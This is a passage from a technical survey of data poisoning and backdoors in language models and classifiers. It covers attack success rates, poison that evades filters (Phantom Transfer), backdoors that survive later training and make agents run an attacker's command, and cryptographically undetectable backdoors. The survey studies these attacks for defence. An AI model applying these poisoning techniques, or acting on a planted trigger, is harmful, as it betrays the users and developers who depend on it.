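Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *Homeopathic Learning*. In language models and an image classifier, a small set of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on its own could plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

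The spam filter shows why. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a filter only on the 50 spam messages that contain "marmalade lighthouse" and carry the label "not spam". The filter could fit them by letting everything through, without using the phrase. If the developer adds ordinary spam with correct labels, letting everything through no longer fits the data, and the phrase becomes the obvious difference between the spam labeled "not spam" and the rest. Clarke and colleagues used a toy model to show how clean examples can resolve this ambiguity.

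Theorems about the poisoned share of the training data assume that clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. Here, clean examples instead help the learner find the trigger, because it can compare them with the poisoned examples.

### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Their tests suggest it might not. They trained backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer can write such examples for behaviour that safety training already covers, such as answering harmful requests,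 but not for behaviour the developer hasn't thought of.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, in three stages: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine.

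They tested two triggers: a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. For each test prompt, they sampled 32 responses and counted a success if any of them contained the command. The table gives the success rates for sets of 32 responses and for single responses, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single response |
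|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model's 93% rate counts a success if any of 32 responses contains the command, which makes sense if the attacker needs only one success across many users or sessions. For a single request, the relevant figure is the single-response rate, which is about 51% for the same model. Both rates are alarming for an agent with access to a real machine. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and models trained without poison never produced it.

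Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so neither can explain the difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. However, individual runs varied widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the "any of 32" figure for the natural trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. Three sizes up to 4 billion parameters also provide little basis for predicting results in models hundreds of times larger.

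The 250-document figure does not carry over to this attack. A poisoned share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' documents, which were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment. In additional single runs, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size. With 2,500 documents, which contain slightly more text than the 250 in the gibberish experiment, the best "any of 32" result was 1.4%.

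These runs also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters here. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the "any of 32" figure was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, although the clean data grew steadily from 15 to 100 billion tokens. Differences between random seeds probably explain much of this variation. There is good evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to implant simple behaviour measured straight after poisoning, but nobody has established this for complex behaviour that has to survive later training.

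### Where the theorems fit, and where they don't

The capacity theorem fits the main result of Souly and colleagues, since its formula for the amount of poison does not contain n. However, the amount also depends on the VC dimension d. If d grew in proportion to the number of parameters, backdooring the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest model, or around 5,400 instead of 250. For networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, the formula could easily give a figure of hundreds of millions of poisoned examples.

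This does not contradict the theorem, which also covers learners with no preference for simple functions. The measured count suggests that real training has that preference, and favours learning the rule "gibberish follows this phrase" over memorising each poisoned document. If so, model size matters much less than the simplicity of the rule.

The rate for targeted poisoning, dk/n, does not seem to explain the constant count. It fits the main experiments if d and n grew together, as they may have done, because it then depends only on k. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data at a fixed model size. Going from half to twice the usual amount of text quadruples n and cuts dk/n to a quarter, yet the attack was about as effective. The rate also comes from cases where clean examples of the target compete with poisoned ones, which does not happen when the trigger never appears in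 clean text.

The 2026 theory that comes closest to the experiments, Seddik and Seddik's model, also doesn't match them. When η falls by a factor of 22, as it did here, the model requires a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. Perhaps larger networks respond more strongly to the same phrase, which would explain the discrepancy, but the model can't be used to test this because it consists of a single neuron and its size can't be varied.

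None of these theorems covers gradient descent on a transformer, which is how developers train all the language models discussed here. A transformer is the standard type of network for text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights in many small steps, one batch at a time. The learners in the capacity theorem instead pick a function that fits the whole training set, so the order of the examples doesn't matter.

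The order of training examples strongly affects how well a backdoor attack works. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on enough clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. Poisoned examples at the end of training worked well with a constant learning rate if there were at least 100 of them, but they had little effect when the learning rate shrank over time. A theorem stated only in terms of the set of training examples can't account for these differences.

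The theory predicts that clean data should start to dilute the poison once the trigger occurs often enough in clean text. Souly and colleagues did not vary how common the trigger was. Doing so would show whether the near-constant count comes from an absence of contrary evidence, as the capacity theorem suggests, or from something else about how these models learn.

### Damage to ordinary text

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared models trained on partly corrupted data with clean models of the same design and training length. The poisoned models had higher perplexity on clean text, and the relative increase was roughly proportional to η^a, where the exponent a is not a whole number and varies with model size and training length.

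A simple argument predicts a = 2. Suppose a model has one weight w, the clean data give a loss of w²/2, and the poison gives a loss of (w − 1)²/2. The best weight for clean data is 0. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − η)w²/2 + η(w − 1)²/2,

and the minimum is at w = η. The clean loss there is η²/2. The poison moves the weight by an amount proportional to η, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move costs only the square of that amount. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of weights if the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is a proper minimum, curving upwards in every direction. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the damage.

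An exponent other than 2 means that some assumption fails. The proposed explanation assumes that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds t falls as t^(−q), and the learner clips values above a threshold τ to limit the effect of outliers. A higher threshold preserves more of the information in rare examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence.

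In their solvable model, with the number of weights proportional to the number of examples, the total damage is approximately

A·τ^(−q) + B·η·τ²,

where A and B are constants. The first term is the information lost to clipping and the second is the effect of the poison. The best threshold balances the two, and the damage is then proportional to η^(q/(q+2)). If there are far more examples than weights, the exponent is 2 − 2/q instead.

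For q = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the damage by a factor of 10 when data are scarce and by a factor of 100 when they are plentiful. Under the smooth argument, the damage would fall by a factor of 10,000. The exponents differ because, when data are scarce, most weights receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the few that do. When data are plentiful, every weight receives some poison, and clean examples dilute it.

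Developers don't usually clip a language model's training data like this. Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training has a similar effect, because some patterns take so long to learn that training stops before the model learns them. Longer training recovers more of these patterns but also gives the poison more time to affect the model. In a model with about 168 million parameters, they found signs of the heavy tail that the theory requires, meaning a large number of directions in which the loss is nearly flat and learning is slow. The rest of the link to real training is a hypothesis, which assumes, for example, that training happens to stop close to the point where the two effects balance.

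The exponent a does not directly measure backdoor risk. Halder and colleagues did not test whether any trigger worked, and they used larger poisoned shares than most studies of attacks. They also warn that their law may not extend to very small η, the range that includes the 250-document attack. Random corruption can damage a model's general quality without planting a backdoor. A backdoor can also work while general quality stays the same. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one.

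The linear version of Seddik and Seddik's model shows why a small amount of poison can affect a backdoor's success rate much more than accuracy on clean inputs. For a trigger of fixed strength, a small amount of poison raises the success rate in proportion to η but changes clean accuracy only in proportion to η². If the attacker uses a tenth as much poison, the gain in success rate shrinks by a factor of about 10 and the change in clean accuracy by a factor of about 100. Accuracy tests therefore become less informative about backdoors as attacks get smaller.

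### Does size make security impossible?

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) drew a much broader conclusion from the theory, arguing that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure because they need huge amounts of user data, have enormous numbers of parameters, and learn from people who differ widely. The impossibility claim rests on a theorem that no method can guarantee better than a certain accuracy when estimating the average of the honest users' data.

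According to this argument, there isn't enough verified text to train a large model. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, whereas a billion people typing 300 words a day produce about 10^15 words in a decade. Developers therefore use text from people they can't check, some of whom are malicious. Training repeatedly averages the weight changes computed from different users' data. An attacker who can corrupt that average can corrupt the model.

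Their theorem on averages uses two possible worlds again. Suppose n users each supply a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point at most a distance R from the centre of a ball. Of these users, n − k supply the same point on one side of the ball, and k supply the point directly opposite. In one world, the k users are the attackers. In the other, they are an honest minority, and the attackers are k members of the majority. The honest averages in the two worlds are 2kR/(n − k) apart, so any estimate is off by at least half of that in one of them:

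kR/(n − k) = R · η/(1 − η).

This is the bound from the prize-draw bulletin, multiplied by R. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that R grows as the square root of the number of parameters, which gives R = 1,000,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the squared error can't be guaranteed to be below about a million. They conclude that little can be guaranteed for large models.

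A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000, which is only 0.1% of R. At the same η, a model with only 100 parameters would have R = 10 and an unavoidable distance of about 0.01, also 0.1% of R. The absolute error grows with the model because it is summed over more parameters, but the relative error depends only on η. The theorem therefore does not show that a larger model is easier to corrupt in this relative sense.

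The proof also requires an honest minority that looks exactly like the attackers and differs as much as possible from everyone else. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be made secure when a majority of users are honest, all the honest users draw on the same source, and each supplies enough data. So the argument depends on how much honest users differ. They disagree about who is the greatest tennis player, one of the paper's examples. On such a question, an attacker with 0.1% of the data can pass for a small group of fans, but may change the average opinion by only about 0.1%. On questions where nearly all honest users agree, the attacker has no honest minority to imitate.

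The step from averages to language models is weaker still. Averaging is itself a simple learning problem, so a method that could secure every learning problem would have to secure averages too. The theorem rules out such a universal method, but it doesn't follow that predicting text is one of the problems that can't be secured. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the more cautious claim that securing a large model is "very unlikely to be easier" than securing an average. They also cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as directly tampering with the updates, but it covers linear and logistic regression, not transformers. Also, an error in the weights may not change the model's behaviour, since very different weights can produce the same answers.

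Their claim about data has held up better. Developers still train on large amounts of text from people they can't check, and the experiments confirm that a few malicious contributors can do real harm. But the bound on averages doesn't explain that harm. With η = 0.00016%, it guarantees the attacker a shift of only 0.00016% of R, but that share of poisoned text was enough to plant a working backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

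## Can poisoned data or its effects be detected?

If a few hundred documents can backdoor a large language model, a developer would want to find them before training, or at least find the backdoor afterwards. Both tasks are hard because poisoned data can look just like unusual but legitimate data.

### Detection as a statistical test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) models detection as working out the result of a fair coin toss. On heads, all n training examples come from the clean distribution. On tails, each example has a probability η of coming from a second distribution, which the attacker chose. The detector has to work out which way the coin fell, and random guessing gives an error of 50%.

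A defender who has only a finished model and some clean examples faces the hardest task. The task is easier if the defender also has the training data, and easier still with a complete description of the clean distribution. A defender who also knows the attacker's distribution can search the mail for the trigger phrase "marmalade lighthouse".

A universal detector has to work without knowing the attack. It must keep its error below some level α for every clean distribution and every attacker's distribution that overlaps with it by at most β, where 0 means the two have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. The overlap must be limited because nobody can detect poison that is distributed exactly like clean data.

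Pichler and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples and any overlap is allowed, no universal detector can guarantee an error below 50%, even if the defender has the training data and a complete description of the clean distribution. This means that for every detector, there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than a coin toss.

When the number of possible examples is finite, the limit comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Suppose there are a trillion possible messages, all equally likely in clean mail. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws all the poison from that list, which gives an overlap of 0.1%. Every poisoned message could also appear in clean mail, so the only clue is that draws from a billion messages start to repeat sooner than draws from a trillion. But a set of 5,000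 poisoned messages has only about a 1% chance of containing a repeat, and without one it can't be distinguished from a clean set.

If A is the number of possible examples (the "alphabet size") and L = ln(1/(2α)), Pichler and colleagues' bound is

n ≥ √(L²/4 + (βA − 1)L) − L/2,

which is close to √(βAL) when A is large. For the trillion messages and an error of 10%, a universal detector needs at least 40,000 examples. The poisoned fraction η does not appear, because the bound holds even if the attacker supplied every example. The number of extra clean examples doesn't appear either, so collecting more of them can't get round the bound.

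The table gives the bound for some common datasets, with an error of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples it has | Examples a universal detector needs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 60,000 | 10^3697 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 10^942 |
| Adult | Census records | About 49,000 | About 3 billion |
| Iris | Flower measurements | 150 | About 60 |

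Iris is the only dataset large enough that the bound does not rule out detection, but this does not show that detection is possible. A second theorem guarantees that a universal detector exists once the number of examples, n, exceeds roughly A²·ln(2A/α)/(2η²). For Iris, that is more than 40 trillion examples, even if all of them are poisoned.

The figures for images count every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all of these look like static. But if only one grid in 10^7000 were a plausible photograph, and all plausible photographs were equally likely, a detector for CIFAR-10 would still need about 10^197 examples.

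A more serious objection is that the theorem lets the attacker use any distribution, even if training on it would not produce a useful backdoor. A billion messages picked at random have no feature in common, so an ordinary learner trained on a few of them would not treat the rest the same way. Hiding a working trigger this thoroughly takes cryptography, as in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), where the attacker carries out the training. A trigger planted through data has to be simple enough for the learner to pick up, so the defender has a pattern to look for.

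Pichler and colleagues partly answered this objection with a toy example in which the backdoor does work. The detector in the example combines the features of each data point into one number and checks whether these numbers have the same distribution as in clean data. An attacker who knows the formula can shift the poisoned examples and flip their labels without changing that distribution. With 150 examples, about half of them poisoned, the classifier's boundary moved a long way and the test detected nothing unusual. However, this attack defeats only detectors of that type.

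### Comparing the data with a clean sample

A defender who has the training data and some clean examples must decide whether the two come from the same source. This is a version of out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs unlike those seen before. Pichler and colleagues proved that a defender with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows the attack in full if and only if this problem is learnable for the distributions in question. The universal detector fails because the set of distributions it must handle is too broad to be learnable, so a defender has to find good reasons to narrow that set.

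In Manoj and Blum's capacity theorem, triggered inputs never occur in clean data, so β is zero and the lower bound disappears. A developer with a complete description of honest mail could then flag every message that doesn't fit it. In practice, the developer has only a sample of honest mail, and most rare phrases missing from the sample are harmless.

### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion from examples. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Photographs of cats in hats are plausible training data, but a model trained on the altered collection tended to classify other things with a hat as cats. They also found that pasting a tennis ball into a photograph could make a model trained on unpoisoned data classify it as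 a tennis ball. Without further assumptions, a detector has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls.

Existing detectors therefore rely on assumptions, which are often unstated. Many assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representation of the data. The spectral signatures method, for instance, searches that representation for directions in which a few examples vary unusually. Other detectors assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a detector relies on can try to violate it.

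Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measured a feature's strength by how much the model's score on examples with that feature rises when the training set gains one more such example. For a backdoor to work, this score must go from low to high as the number of poisoned examples increases from zero to k, so it must climb steeply somewhere in that range. They assumed that it climbs faster, by some margin, than the score for any other equally common feature.

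To measure this, Khaddaj and colleagues trained many models on random halves of the data. For each example, they then fitted a weighted sum that predicts the model's score on that example based on which training examples were present. Poisoned examples raise one another's scores, so the method looks for the group with the strongest mutual influence. They proved that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the margin is large enough and the weighted sums are accurate enough. Finding the best group is computationally hard, so in practice they used an approximate search and usually deleted the most suspicious 10% of examples.

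The table shows accuracy on triggered images after retraining on the filtered data, for three of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10. In the attacks with correct labels, the attacker can weaken the natural features of the poisoned images so that the model relies more on the trigger.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Assumes poison doesn't help on clean data | Assumes trigger is strongest feature |
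|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, natural features weakened, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, natural features intact, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Each assumption was useful against at least one attack. The strongest-feature assumption was the most dependable, although the defence based on it reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The defence also failed at first in one of the eight settings, because half the data contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was therefore zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved this.

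The method required training 100,000 models for each attack, which rules it out for large language models. It also doesn't distinguish malicious patterns from coincidental ones, so in the town with a real Marmalade Lighthouse café, it might well delete the café's newsletters. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no basis for singling out the trigger. That is reasonable as a definition, but the second-strongest feature may be enough for an attacker.

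### Could a developer skip detection and train a resistant model?

Under Manoj and Blum's equivalence, training a model that resists backdoors is no easier than finding the poison, so it may not avoid the problem. They assume the developer knows every change an attacker might use as a trigger. They measure resistance by the *robust loss*, the share of examples on which at least one possible trigger makes the model wrong. If the possible triggers for a spam filter were 10,000 phrases, a filter with low robust loss would have to recognise nearly all spam whichever phrase the sender added.

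Developers can also use robust loss to test for poison. A robust filter has to ignore the trigger phrase, so it can't fit both the ordinary spam and the poisoned messages. To run the test, developers train the filter to minimize robust loss. If the loss stays high, the data are corrupt. If it is low, the filter resists every trigger on the list, and any poison in the data has done little harm. Manoj and Blum proved that this test works with enough data, and in a trial on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the amount of poison.

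Their equivalence has two directions:

- **From filtering to resistance.** Suppose a method keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some model has low robust loss. Training for robust loss on that set then gives a model that resists triggers on new inputs too. The proof allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned.
- **From resistance to filtering.** A resistant model gives triggered spam its true label and so disagrees with the attacker's false one, which exposes the example. Here the poisoned share can be at most a sixth, and the learner has to withstand twice as much poison as the filter will face. Manoj and Blum regard this factor of two as a limitation of their analysis.

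Both directions require the robust loss to have a finite VC dimension, and both concern the amount of data needed, not computing time. A fast method for one problem gives a fast method for the other only if the developer can minimise robust loss efficiently. This is possible for linear classifiers with suitably limited triggers but may be infeasible in other cases.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing the possible triggers, which for a language model include topics and styles. If the developer makes the list very broad to be safe, it will include changes that alter the right answer.

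### Poison that passes inspection

Catching even ordinary poison requires a very accurate filter. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned data. An attacker who can add 250,000 documents would still get about 250 past it, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor in the previous section. False alarms matter too. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents will flag about 100,000 of them. The developer could delete these with little loss, but checking them by hand to find out whether there was an attack would be slow.

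Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced poisoned data that filters could hardly detect. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, while concisely answering a standard set of 52,000 requests. They then deleted every answer in which a keyword list or another language model detected a hint of the target. The remaining answers were short and dull, such as a temperature converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but other models trained on them still came to favour the target.

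The attack survived 11 defences. One used a language model as a filter and gave it a full description of the attack and its target. Another rewrote every answer in different words. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when the researchers asked for its favourite in 50 different ways. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | Random 10% of data deleted | Informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
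|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The main filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the same as their false-alarm rate. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a conventional backdoor triggered by a nonsense word. Spectral signatures and three similar methods also failed.

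This attack needs far more access than the 250-document one. In the main experiments, all the training examples were poisoned, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack is a realistic threat when a developer takes a whole dataset from one supplier, but not when an attacker can edit only a few web pages.

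The results also don't show that the dataset as a whole was undetectable. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have. It identified the source of an answer about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five sources. That is too weak for deleting individual answers, and the attack survived this filtering for three of the four targets. But a weak signal can add up over thousands of answers from the same source. Pichler and colleagues' detector only tests whether a dataset contains poison, which can be possible even when finding the poisoned examples is not.

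### Poison that is harmless on its own

A developer might instead train a small test model on a suspicious batch of data and see how it behaves. Clarke and colleagues' work on homeopathic learning, in which clean data strengthen a backdoor, shows how this test can fail. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task when its instructions asked only for a passing grade. Under those instructions, an open model with 8 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone. When clean answers to similar tasks replaced 80% of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under ordinary instructions, so the behaviour depended on the trigger instructions.

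A second experiment gave a larger effect. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name "Michael". No list contained a German word, and a model trained on them never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists written without that instruction for other prompts to the training data, the model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training does not explain the change.

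Clarke and colleagues' toy model of this effect is a ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalising large weights. Let u be the weight on the task and v the weight on the trigger. Each of the k poisoned examples has both features and carries the unwanted trait, so it pulls u + v towards 1. Each of m clean examples has only the task and pulls u towards 0. With penalties a and c on the two weights, training minimises

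k(u + v − 1)² + (m + a)u² + cv²,

and the minimum is at

v = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + m)).

Ordinary test questions contain the trigger but not the task, so v is the strength of the backdoor. The task makes up much more of each example than a name does, so a small weight on it has a large effect, and a is much smaller than c. So without clean data, the model associates the trait with the task, and the backdoor stays weak. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and k = 5,000, v is 3%. Adding 5,000 clean examples raises v to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%.

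Clean examples that don't resemble the poisoned ones provide little evidence about the task, so m has less effect or none. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The regression doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison can work alone, as about 50,000 examples did in another model. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning of two small language models and a digit classifier. Still, they suggest that developers should test a suspicious batch by mixing it with clean examples of the same kind.

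### Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can look for a trigger and train the model to ignore it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues found that other changes to the input may still activate the backdoor afterwards. They backdoored image classifiers and measured the average shift the trigger caused in the model's internal representation. They then searched for small changes to each image that would shift its representation in the same direction and produce the attacker's label.

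On CIFAR-10, two published repair methods cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where chance is about 10%. But new changes found by search still worked on 63% to 87% of images. Training a model to ignore these changes didn't reliably help either, because another search usually found more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Abad and colleagues did not report how often their search succeeds on models that never had a backdoor. Small, computed changes can push ordinary image classifiers towards almost any label, so some of the 63% to 87% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. An attacker would also need access to the model to compute a new change for every image, which is much harder than adding a fixed phrase. But the experiment shows that a low success rate for the known trigger is poor evidence that a repaired model is safe. Abad and colleagues also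 see an advantage for defenders, who can detect a backdoor by finding any input that activates it, not just the original trigger.

Knowing which behaviour to look for helps detect backdoors in language models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows the behaviour of concern, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the behaviour appeared. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found it, and instead produced strings that break the safety training in general.

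However, the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. A defender could try every single token in a model's vocabulary, but a trigger like "marmalade lighthouse" takes at least two tokens, and 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. Some attacks have no trigger string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers poisoning that affects a whole type of task, where the auditor knows neither the task nor the planted content. In Phantom Transfer, asking a model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the simple attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a mention of Reagan.

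### Which assumptions are worth making?

Pichler and colleagues state that their theorem does not rule out detectors aimed at particular attacks. The experiments suggest that an assumption is most useful when the attacker can't violate it without weakening the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption partly meets this condition, since a trigger with little effect on the model is of little use. Knowing the harmful behaviour is likewise useful because the attacker needs that behaviour to appear. Assumptions about what poison looks like are easier to evade. *GradSentry* (2026), for example, relies on a finding that poisoned examples push a model's weights in a wider spread of directions than clean ones do. It removed poison well in fine-tuning tests, but the finding doesn't exclude the possibility that an attacker could design poison without this property.

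A defender who chooses a model's training data and design can also test it for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority poses as a customer and orders such a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority then trains its own models with the same data and design, and checks whether the company's model differs from them too much. This method can't test a company that trains on private data, and the paper offers no guarantee against a company that adapts its attack to the test. A large difference may also have an innocent cause, such as training for too few steps.

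Pichler and colleagues found that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often a defence would wrongly flag a clean one. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches every backdoor but also flags 5% of clean models, about 98% of the models it flags will be clean.

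## Can data alone plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hidden?

The limits on detection in the previous section come from missing information, since poisoned data can look just like clean data. Cryptography can hide a backdoor even when all the evidence is present, because no algorithm can extract that evidence in a reasonable time. Someone who trains the model can plant such a backdoor. An attacker who only supplies data faces tighter limits, although the proof covers only attacks that work through labels.

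A trigger can be secret in two ways. A fixed phrase such as "marmalade lighthouse" works like a password: a defender may never guess it, but anyone who sees it in use can copy it or block it. An attacker might prefer a trigger that works like a signature. Each spam message could end with a code computed from the rest of the message and a secret key, and the filter would let the message through only if the code was right. Every message would need a different code, so a defender who had seen a thousand codes still couldn't recognise the next one.

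### When the attacker trains the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers a company that trains models for customers. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. This guarantee is stronger when it holds against testers with white-box access, who can read all the weights, than when it holds only against testers who can submit inputs and see the outputs.

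The paper's first construction adds a signature checker to any existing model. In a spam filter, the checker would treat some unimportant details of a message, such as its spacing, as a digital signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the filter's answer. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find a message on which the altered filter and the original disagree, even after seeing other such messages. However, a tester who reads the weights might notice the checker, so the guarantee covers only testers who can't read them.

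The second construction withstands white-box testers but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The honest training method fills that layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed, and learns only how to combine the layer's outputs. The attacker instead draws the numbers from a distribution with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. This direction works as a password, because adding it to any input flips the sign of every output of the layer and therefore the model's answer. Finding the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe to be intractable.

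The attacker in this second construction uses the customer's own training data and follows the prescribed algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. A customer who checked every other step of training would still receive a backdoored model.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. They also pointed out that, in the one-layer construction, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those made with the key. Their backdoor lets the attacker change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. For example, the attacker could disguise one item as another in a system that compares images. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

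Their theorem needs three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, which reduces p input values to a much smaller number q.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list of p values, each +1 or −1, then draws each row of the random table so that its dot product with the list is almost zero. Adding the list to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much.

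The table looks normal because almost any random table of this shape has many lists with the same property, though they are too hard to find. The attacker knows one only because they chose it before drawing the table. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would learn little from finding such a list, since honestly trained models have them too.

This undetectability is statistical, so even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(q/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. With p = 10,000 and q = 100, that is 0.1, so a tester might be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of this order.

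Two more papers extend the idea to other kinds of model. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), the attacker again runs the training. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) study modern deep networks in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

Someone who can only edit web pages cannot use any of these constructions. The signature checker requires changing the model, and the other two proven constructions require choosing the random numbers. A developer who trains a model in-house controls both. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* suggests that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures find traces of it. The paper does not prove this, and the Phantom Transfer attack has since evaded spectral signatures. But evading every efficient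 detector is much harder than evading particular ones, and according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no poisoning attack has been proven to evade every efficient detector.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

If a defender can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, they might still notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modelled this as a game:

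1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a source of inputs and an honest function from the hypothesis class.
2. Chance picks one input from the source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but agree with the honest function on all but a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function and an ordinary input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, and has to work out which.

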